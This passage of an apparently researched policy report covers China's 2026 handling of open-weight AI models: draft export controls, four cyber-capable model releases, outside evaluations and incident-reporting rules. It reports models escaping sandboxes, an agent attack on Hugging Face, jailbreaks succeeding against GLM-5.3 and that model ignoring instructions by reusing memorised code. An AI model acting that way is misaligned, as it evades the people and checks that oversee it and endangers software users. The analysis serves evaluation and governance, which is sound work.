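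Withholding a model's weights prevents outsiders from retraining it, whatever the company's reason. But a company that withholds weights for money will publish them when publishing is more profitable, however dangerous the model is. A safety decision should leave evidence, such as a test result that crossed a threshold or a condition under which the company would publish after all. Ding and Anderson mention the unreleased Qwen4-Max weights in an article about developers reducing their models' hacking abilities, but that context alone is not evidence of a safety decision. Alibaba may have had both motives in November, but its earlier record gives no reason to assume that safety came first.

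### Xi's speech and the idea of tiers

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the meetings suggested treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

Ten days later Xi Jinping gave his first keynote in the nine-year history of the Shanghai conference. He made four points, on openness, safety, cultural diversity and global governance. On safety, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control", in the translation Schaefer read out on the Trivium China Podcast.

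Schaefer thought the order mattered, because Chinese leaders often list principles by priority and Xi put openness first. She still expected a sharp increase in regulation. Webster is more sceptical about how much Xi committed to open weights. The phrase for "open source and openness" comes from the 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have had language models in mind. Kristy Loke, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, argues that Xi's openness includes sharing know-how and infrastructure as well as weights. On that view, Beijing could restrict some weights without going back on the speech, so what officials will allow can't be predicted from the speech alone.

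Officials have security reasons to like open weights. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no provider can cut it off. But a Chinese agency could get the weights under a private contract, so these benefits don't require publishing them. Publication is more useful for foreign policy. On 16 July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which aims to help developing countries obtain AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, wrote that countries receiving open Chinese models would naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

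Chinese scholars had proposed regulating models according to their risk, an approach called tiered governance (分级管理). At a discussion held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels. For basic, general-purpose open technology, developers would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon.

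In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, explained the same logic to a general audience. In August, Cheung and Wang concluded that Beijing was converging on tiers, but acknowledged that the idea had not yet entered legislation.

### The October draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The ministries would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

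The proposed bans cover AI that meets set thresholds, writes malicious code that it keeps altering to avoid detection, and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents made for such settings, and models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most tightly protected category. Models trained on "important data", a broader category of information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy, would need a licence. The ministries would exempt a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer met other conditions, or if the data were lawfully public. Some reports wrongly apply the terms "core" and "important" to the models instead of their training data. For example, an analyst quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and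 PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of banning "core" models and restricting "important" ones.

The broadest item concerns the core technology of leading models, including the weights, source code and training methods. A model would fall under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the global top ten on public evaluations.

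ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no Chinese model was estimated to have exceeded the first threshold by 20 October. The most any had used was about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. Four had exceeded the second threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Size is the more revealing measure in China because developers short of chips often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. But a company could avoid the second threshold by keeping a model just below 2 trillion parameters. That would be difficult to square with Alibaba's plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says were announced in September.

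The third test is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety performance and training efficiency, but the ministries did not name a body to do the ranking. ChinaTalk points out that a top-ten place in any one category could be enough. On a literal reading, a model could therefore need an export licence because of its high safety ranking alone.

The export rules for a listed model would depend on how it leaves China, according to Xinhua's summary of the commerce ministry's explanations. Foreign customers could use the model through an API, app or website without an export licence, and people could run a lightweight version on their own devices without one. Installing the full model abroad would count as an export, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Publishing the weights would also qualify for an automatic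 licence, which the ministry promised to approve more or less on submission. The controls would not apply to technology that was already public.

A developer would therefore face a harder procedure for giving its weights to a single foreign bank than for publishing them for anyone to download. This difference makes more sense as a way to protect Chinese technology and support open source than as protection against misuse, since the ministry could identify the bank but hackers could download the published weights. The bans on malicious code do address misuse directly, though.

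It is unclear whether those bans would cover general-purpose language models. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian (2026), in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, that companies could seek licences for restricted technologies but could not export banned ones. A general-purpose model might learn to write the kind of malicious code the ministries want to ban. If the ministries counted that ability as the banned technology, the model's developer presumably could not publish the weights. If they counted only tools built for attack, the ban would hardly affect language models. In November, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) called the scope of the controlled technologies "unsettled".

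The exemption for public technology could also speed up releases. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish models that exceed the thresholds before the catalogue becomes final.

### What is already in force

The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the bans and licences were still proposals two days later, when Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) reported that the consultation had ended. Since 16 October, however, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the commerce ministry, including exports already under way. This rule applies until the final catalogue takes effect. The ministries' announcement lists transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put a technology's owner under foreign control. The last case would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus, a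 Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities forced the companies to reverse that purchase.

The announcement does not explicitly mention publishing weights, but the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. According to the account Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 23 October, which would mean registration took them a week at most. The account speaks for the state and was trying to calm fears of a ban, so it had reason to choose examples that went smoothly. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim register, and ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants the data to help decide what to license.

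In a statement in early November, the planning agency promised faster work on safety standards and ethical guidelines, and an official said China intended to build security measures into the development process, Ding and Anderson report. Such standards could apply to a developer whatever form of release it later chose, whereas export controls apply only when technology leaves the country.

### How settled Beijing's position is

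The October draft appears to support Cheung and Wang, since it has bans, ordinary licences, automatic licences and free exports. The commerce ministry described the approach as "tiered and classified" in answers that IT之家 published. The most important difference from Chen's tiers is that Chen wanted a security assessment before a company opened a frontier model, while the ministries offer an automatic licence. So far, Beijing has not used its tiers to slow open releases.

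The draft also helps to explain why lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues in July that the government was not pressing them to close their weights, although the press had reported talks about restrictions. The visitors thought that the labs might not know about the plans, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the planned limits might be narrower than a general ban on open weights. The limits that the ministries proposed three months later were narrower than a general ban.

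Webster's view that Beijing has not settled the balance also still holds, because the most difficult case has not been decided. An automatic licence gives officials advance notice of a release and a procedure they could later make stricter. Before the draft appeared, Schaefer guessed that Beijing might let people use a new model online at once but hold back the weights until the model passed a security assessment. The ministries did not propose this, but they could get much the same result by ending automatic approval for some models.

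Webster doubts that dissidents using open models would persuade leaders to do so, because the state already monitors the platforms on which dissidents would need to reach people. He takes cyberattacks more seriously, but thinks a dangerous model matters only if somebody has the skill, computing power and motive to use it and doesn't already have an equally good tool. A demonstration that a model had helped to create a new pathogen could alarm leaders more. Even then, officials might prefer to require safer training data or better refusals.

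Another reason for patience is that Chinese models trail American ones, usually by an estimated six months. If that estimate is right, American companies should meet new dangers first. Beijing can watch what happens, block the next Chinese release if necessary and copy whatever safeguards work. Several Chinese experts made this point to Webster. Their argument gained some support in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and TC260's framework described such escapes in September.

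The argument has two weak points. First, published weights cannot be recalled, so a warning from America can stop only the models that Chinese companies have not yet released. Kimi K3's weights had been public for only a few days or weeks when the model got around the British institute's sandbox in August. Second, the leading American companies keep their best models closed. They can therefore show Beijing what a powerful model does on its maker's servers but not what strangers do with a copy after removing its refusals, which Chinese developers are likely to find out first.

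## Four release decisions made in 2026

Between August and November 2026, four Chinese developers released models that were good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and each handled the risk differently. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Tencent reduced Hy4's cyber capabilities, and Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. Z.ai's decision produced the most evidence, because several outside organisations tested GLM-5.3 over the following two months.

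### GLM-5.3 and its unexpected hacking skill

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company kept the base model of the previous version, GLM-5.2, and changed only the post-training. Cyber ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up that training, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, which gives these scores:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 |
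|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws in source code and proving they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Attacks completed, out of 869 tasks, in two hours and in six | 29 and 39 | 105 and 130 | 181 and 247 |

Baptista and Chen, reporting on the launch for Reuters, attribute the figures in the last column to Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's model at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. However, it had improved most at exploitation, which is the more useful skill to criminals.

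Z.ai called the new ability "emergent". According to KrASIA, the company said it had not trained a dedicated cybersecurity model, and that the skill appeared as GLM-5.3 practised longer and more varied software tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports instead that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

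*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reconciles the two. In its account, Z.ai deliberately added exercises that rewarded the model for finding flaws, but did not intend the model to become more than twice as good at exploiting them. If so, Z.ai chose which skill to train but misjudged how much the model would improve. Developers can also leave such exercises out, as Moonshot did two months later.

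### The two-week hold

Z.ai said at the launch that it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before.

While it held back the weights, Z.ai offered the model through its API and through coding subscriptions costing $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a trusted access programme, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

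Z.ai also said it used software to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and post-training to teach the model to reject malicious tasks. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged on launch day that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

The most useful work of those weeks was probably the search for flaws in other people's software. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had run Z.ai's models on real open-source projects, and experts then screened the results and removed duplicates. That left 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high, a more serious rating. The vulnerabilities included flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers.

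Z.ai set up a public ledger to track whether each flaw had been disclosed. On launch day, Z.ai had disclosed 53, about 2%. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which means the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and keeps the details secret until they have had time to write a fix. Z.ai also started a programme called Open Source Shield, which audits selected projects and gives their maintainers access to Z.ai's model for defensive work.

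Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, fourteen days after the launch. The licence requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than a set amount to pass a security review by Z.ai, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. GLM-5.2 had come out under the permissive MIT licence. The new condition gives Z.ai some influence over large hosting companies, which could lose a business by breaking the licence, but not over criminals with private copies.

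The delay seems to have done Z.ai little commercial harm. It kept selling access to the model, and for two weeks no other cloud company could download the model and undercut its price. The launch also brought it flattering comparisons with Anthropic's Mythos programme. A longer delay would have done more harm, because DeepSeek released its much cheaper V4.1-Flash in September.

Z.ai moved faster with a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. On 20 August it put the model on OpenRouter and the coding platform OpenCode under the name Ox Alpha, without revealing who had made it. Six days later it confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights under the MIT licence, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). The hold on the full model was not due to end for another two days.

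By then, Flash had processed about 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. A company can learn from an anonymous trial whether developers like a model, but a security researcher who notices something dangerous during the trial doesn't know whom to warn. Z.ai may have tested Flash thoroughly in private, but it announced no hold. Its shares closed more than 12% higher in the next session.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

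The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and put it about four months behind the American frontier, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The comparison included some American models available only to vetted users. The research organisation Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on cyber tests, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a longer lag behind closed models. The two estimates use different sets of tests.

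Anthropic followed on 29 September with its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic competes directly with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see open ones as dangerous. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's researchers counted complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts by GLM-5.3 and 56 of 410 by Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic had announced in the spring. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, Mythos in 6%, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in none.

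Anthropic also had security researchers work with GLM-5.3 on unreported flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The work took about a day and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai had published without a hold, built an attack from two publicly known flaws in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices.

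Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. They reported that the same approaches failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

Japan's AI Safety Institute at first got almost the opposite result on ability. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute ran the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 per task, against 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The testers then read the logs and found that in 32 of the tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted its code to the grading tool, so it scored zero on them regardless of what it had written.

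They corrected three settings in the software that connects the model to the test and reran the test. GLM-5.3 now averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, which was included for comparison. In eight tasks, GLM-5.3 reached the highest of the test's five levels, where the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.8 reached it in one task and GLM-5.2 in none. On 2 October the institute had reported that advanced attack skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It published the new result on 30 October.

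A faulty setup can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless, and a developer eager to launch has less reason than an outsider to question a reassuring score. In this case Z.ai had not understated the ability. Its published 54.4% equals about 8.7 points on the Japanese scale, close to the institute's 8.34. CAISI got about 9.8, but it took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers made only one.

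The Japanese institute tested the JavaScript engine alone. A real browser has further defences, including a sandbox, so controlling the engine does not by itself give an attacker control of the computer. The flaws were also publicly known, and the model might have seen solutions to them in training.

The security company Irregular found direct evidence of this kind of memory in October. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately placed in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, code the model remembered from training contributed to the answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In separate tests, the model repeatedly output remembered code even though Irregular had told it not to. CyberGym also uses known flaws, so part of the 84.5% that Z.ai reported could come from memory. Memory is a much less likely explanation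 for the results of Anthropic's experiment, because the browser flaws in it had not been reported before.

Irregular also tested the model on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several dependent steps across a network. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten similar but not identical scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai did not immediately comment.

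Anthropic's commercial interest matters little to its finding on the model's ability, because a Japanese and an American government body reached much the same conclusion with their own tests. Its comparison of safeguards is weaker evidence, because Anthropic was testing its own product against a rival's. Other Chinese open-weight models are also a fairer comparison for Z.ai's model than Claude, whose weights nobody outside Anthropic can alter. In July, NIST (2026) judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

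Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* questions how many criminals could afford to misuse the full model. It estimates that generating 100 million tokens on the eight high-end chips the model needs would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422 in rental fees. That would stop a teenager but hardly a ransomware gang. The Japanese institute also cites reports that some attackers have avoided paying for chips by running open-weight models in hijacked cloud accounts.

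### What Moonshot's data removal achieved

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, during development the company removed cyber-related text and vulnerability research from the mid-training material and from the environments in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards, but kept the general coding material. Mid-training comes between a model's first general training and its post-training.

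Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

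Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. It did double the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and the test may be too easy to show the full difference between the two versions, since the unfiltered one scores above 90%. Even so, the "reduced" model was far better at hacking than the one Moonshot had published in July.

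One likely reason is that hacking and programming overlap. A model that can read a large program, work out why it fails and try repairs until one works has most of what it needs to find a security flaw, and customers pay for that skill. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 at least partly supports this explanation. Moonshot's filters may also have missed a lot, since discussion of security flaws is scattered through ordinary code and bug reports. Moonshot's two scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing a model trained on the same coding material with stricter filters would help.

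This makes cyber a harder case for data removal than biology. The studies that found data removal did little damage to unrelated abilities dealt with fairly narrow dangerous knowledge. Removing everything useful to a hacker would also remove a good deal of programming data.

Removal still has an advantage over trained refusals, which anyone who downloads the model can strip out, but it can also be undone. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score through post-training alone, and a well-funded group could train K3.1 Pro on the cyber exercises that Moonshot left out. Xiaojian Li, who founded Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing the material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", and that no current method could eliminate the risk completely.

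Moonshot bore some of the cost in computing power, since it needed a second version for the comparison. Defenders lost something as well: Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention, and a weaker hacker is also a weaker inspector. General ability seems to have held up. K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the independent tester Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

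The company published the weights on 4 November, the deadline it had set at launch. Outsiders can test the public version, but they can't repeat the comparison with the unfiltered version, because publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the filtering.

Moonshot also stated a rule for future releases: it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Few Chinese developers had said as much about what they would refuse to publish. But the rule is loose, because the frontier includes closed American models that only vetted organisations can use. Moonshot could publish a model as capable as a slightly older closed model, such as Mythos, without breaking it. The rule would also have allowed the release of GLM-5.3, which trailed the frontier by about four months.

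### Tencent's reduction and Alibaba's silence

Ding and Anderson report that Tencent released Hy4 in early November after reducing its cyber functions. They give no score for the model before or after the reduction and do not describe how Tencent made the change. Yao Shunyu's warning that month was about models in general, so it cannot replace a test result for Hy4.

How Tencent achieved the reduction matters because it promised to publish the weights. If it changed the training, as Moonshot did, the downloaded model will keep the reduction. If it put filters in front of the model on Tencent Cloud, the downloaded model won't include them. The system card that Tencent promised with the weights is the natural place to explain which method it used, ideally with scores for the same model before and after the change.

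Tencent said the Hy4 weights would come soon but set no date, while Z.ai and Moonshot had both committed to a schedule at launch. A company with no deadline can postpone publication without revealing that it found a problem. That makes caution easier, but it leaves customers and outside evaluators unable to tell whether a delay is for safety. Tencent can also wait more easily than a startup because its income from games and WeChat doesn't depend on Hy4 downloads.

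Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which would be the most cautious of the four decisions if safety had been the reason. Ding and Anderson include Alibaba among the developers whose recent models have weaker offensive and better defensive skills, but they quote no safety reason from the company for withholding the weights.

The draft export controls may have influenced Alibaba, in addition to the commercial motive behind its earlier changes of course. Qwen4-Max is above the controls' size threshold, and the consultation on the draft closed the day before the launch.

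Withholding the weights also keeps outsiders from studying the model properly. CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular could examine GLM-5.3 closely because they could get the weights, or at least a version of the model without Z.ai's filters. An evaluator using the Qwen4-Max API can only test the model and Alibaba's filters together, and has to rely on Alibaba for information about the model itself.

### What a short delay can and cannot do

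The precautions differ most in what is left of them after a stranger has a copy of the model:

| Model | Time from launch to public weights | What still protects people from a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 14 days | Fixes for flaws that Z.ai found beforehand, and refusals that the owner can remove |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None after Z.ai revealed its identity | Refusals that the owner can remove |
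| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 12 days | Somewhat lower hacking skill, until somebody retrains the model |
| Hy4 | No date given at launch | Unclear until Tencent explains how it reduced the cyber functions |
| Qwen4-Max | Weights withheld | Alibaba has published no copy to download |

Z.ai's hold could help people who would never use GLM-5.3 themselves. Once a project's maintainers fix a flaw and users install the fix, an attacker gains nothing from that flaw, even with a copy of the model. This benefit lasts however many copies circulate, and it doesn't depend on the model refusing requests.

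But two weeks is very little time for this. The 269 projects had an average of nine reported flaws each. Maintainers had to confirm each flaw, then write, test and release a fix, and users then had to install it. Anthropic's $20.40 attack used two flaws that were already public, and such attacks work on people who have not updated yet.

The search was also limited to the software Z.ai's teams examined. That software included browser engines, yet a few weeks later Anthropic's researchers found flaws in one that had not been publicly reported. Those flaws may have been among Z.ai's embargoed findings, in which case the maintainers, but not the public, had known about them for weeks. If Z.ai had missed them, they show that an audit before release catches only some of the flaws a model can find.

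American companies had in effect given some defenders a much longer head start. By Anthropic's count, the trusted organisations using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 could find may have been fixed before Z.ai published anything. Both companies wanted defenders to find the flaws first, but Z.ai objects to a few closed providers choosing who gets to defend themselves. Its own programme is meant for the open-source maintainers and small security teams left out.

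A published test result can help too. The Japanese institute proposes that security teams use tests like its own to decide which flaws to fix first. Teams would also check whether they run the affected software and whether an attacker could reach it from outside. The institute has not tested whether this improves their decisions, and it warns against delaying a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

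Delaying a release does not let a developer take the weights back afterward. Other developers posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days, and its model card showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

Publishing the weights cannot be undone, so testing them first matters more than how long they are held back. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out. If an outside evaluator working at a similar speed had received GLM-5.3 on launch day, with the service's filters off, a three-week hold would have given Z.ai time to read the results before publishing the weights. Z.ai might not want to give an unreleased model to an American government body, but Concordia AI and CAICT both test models in Beijing.

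Z.ai would also have needed to decide in advance which result would make it withhold the weights. It announced the two-week schedule before the assessments were finished, and met it to the day. Its next flagship model will be the first chance to see whether the company follows the framework it wrote with Concordia AI in November, which recommends outside audits of the weights.

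## Monitoring a released model and reporting incidents

Testers have a few days or weeks to test a model before launch. Afterwards, millions of people use it in ways the testers never tried. In China, a provider that offers a model to the public must monitor it for problems, fix the ones it finds and sometimes report them to the authorities within hours.

### Routine monitoring

The national standard that providers use for filing also covers how a service is run. SAMR requires providers to check what users type, using keywords, classifiers and other tools. If a user enters illegal or harmful content many times in a row, or reaches a set number of such entries in a day, the provider takes measures such as suspending that user's service. The provider chooses the number and must announce the rule.

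This works best against people who ask openly. Someone who asks for bomb-making instructions ten times in an evening will probably reach the limit, but a criminal who asks for help with one small piece of a program at a time may never type anything suspicious. Providers must also monitor continuously for inputs that attack the model itself, such as injection attacks, in which text the model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. SAMR sets no accuracy target for either kind of detection.

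A provider needs enough monitoring staff for the size of its service, though SAMR gives no ratio. SAMR's short list of the staff's duties puts keeping up with national policy first, ahead of analysing complaints. The provider must also give the public at least one way to complain, such as a telephone number or an email address, and set its own time limit for dealing with complaints.

When a provider finds a fault through monitoring, it must deal with it promptly and train the model further to correct it. Further training takes longer than adding a keyword to block the bad answer, and it may change other behaviour, so a provider will often need to block the answer while it prepares the training.

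### TC260's emergency guide

For more serious incidents, TC260 adopted an emergency response guide for generative AI services on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide is advisory and carries no penalties. It is part of a wider effort, and China's national emergency plan of February 2025 had already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025).

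TC260 took its classification from a general standard on cybersecurity incidents, which has ten categories. Three of them matter most for AI services, and AI Safety in China describes what TC260 put in each:

- Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output. TC260's examples include a model that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data.
- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the data a model learns from.
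- Cyberattacks include tampering with the model and denial of service, in which attackers overwhelm a system so that nobody else can use it.

The hacking example gives a provider reason to treat a successful jailbreak as an incident, which the filing standard does not clearly do.

The provider judges severity by how important the affected services and data are, how much business it has lost and how much harm society has suffered. Level 1 is the most severe and would include large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Level 2 includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Level 3 covers significant incidents and level 4 covers general ones.

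Werner (2024) reports in *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* that the December 2024 draft of the guide included a case in which an AI system gave misleading medical information. If a chatbot started recommending a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, under the final guide the provider would already have a response team that had trained and held drills, separate plans for different types and levels of incident, a library of known risks, and contacts outside the company.

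The warning might come from an automatic alert, because TC260 recommends real-time monitoring of inputs, outputs, model parameters and system traffic. The team would then classify the case as a content incident, judge its level and start the matching plan. It could block questions about medicines or suspend the whole service while it looked for the cause. Before restoring the service, it would correct the fault, perhaps by retraining the model, and test the result.

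Incidents at level 3 or above call for an immediate report to the authorities, while level 4 incidents go through routine reporting. Once the case is closed, the team audits its response and updates its plans.

The guide is much less useful for severe risks. AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control or to other dangerous misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. A provider whose agent copied itself to another company's servers could apply the same stages, but TC260 gives no example to help it judge the incident's level. China is also promoting this kind of procedure abroad. In August 2026 MIIT, the phone maker Vivo and other organisations submitted a revised draft on managing generative AI incidents to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency (*2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI*, 2026).

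### Binding rules on cybersecurity incidents

The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, are mandatory for anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including chatbot companies. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main duties to report come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The measures add incident severity levels, deadlines and common reporting channels.

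An incident is an event that harms a network, an information system or its data and applications, and has an adverse effect on the state, society or the economy. A software defect or an employee's mistake can cause one as well as an attack. AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) sets out the thresholds, of which these are the most relevant to a chatbot provider:

| Level | People whose personal information leaks | Direct economic loss | Report required |
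|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 100 million or more | Over 100 million yuan | Yes |
| Major | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan | Yes |
| Significant | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan | Yes |
| General | Fewer | Less | Apparently not |

The last row is uncertain because the measures contain no explicit exemption. AnJie Broad infers the exemption from the official reporting website, which offers only the top three levels.

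A company that operates critical infrastructure has one hour to report an incident to its regulator and the police. Central government bodies have two hours. Everyone else has four hours to tell the internet regulator of their province. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has set up a hotline, 12387, along with a website, a WeChat mini-program, an email address and a fax number.

The other thresholds mostly concern government websites, public utilities and critical infrastructure. Those for the spread of illegal information, such as 10,000 views, apply to official systems and important news sites. A chatbot that gives a million people a harmful answer therefore doesn't clearly meet any numerical threshold unless it also causes large losses. A general clause on "other significant threats" might cover it. Otherwise the Interim Measures apply, which require the provider to report illegal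 content but set no deadline.

China's four-hour deadline is short by international standards. Zhang and colleagues compare it with deadlines elsewhere. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. But these deadlines apply to different events. The American laws were written for frontier models and cover misuse and loss of control, while the Chinese deadline usually applies to leaks, outages or financial losses.

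A company that fails to report faces penalties under the laws on which the reporting rules are based. The Personal Information Protection Law sets the highest, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue in grave cases. Late or false reports that lead to serious harm bring heavier penalties, including for the managers responsible. Officials may reduce or waive the penalty for a company that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported properly.

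### A leak of chat records, worked through

Suppose a startup in Hangzhou runs a chatbot with six million users and doesn't operate critical infrastructure. At nine on a Tuesday morning, an engineer discovers that a server holding chat records has been open to the internet for three days. The access log shows that an unknown visitor copied the records of 1.3 million users, along with their phone numbers.

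This data incident counts as significant under the binding measures because it affects more than one million but fewer than ten million people. According to China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the startup must report to Zhejiang province's internet regulator by 1 p.m. It must also tell the police immediately, because whoever copied the records may have committed a crime.

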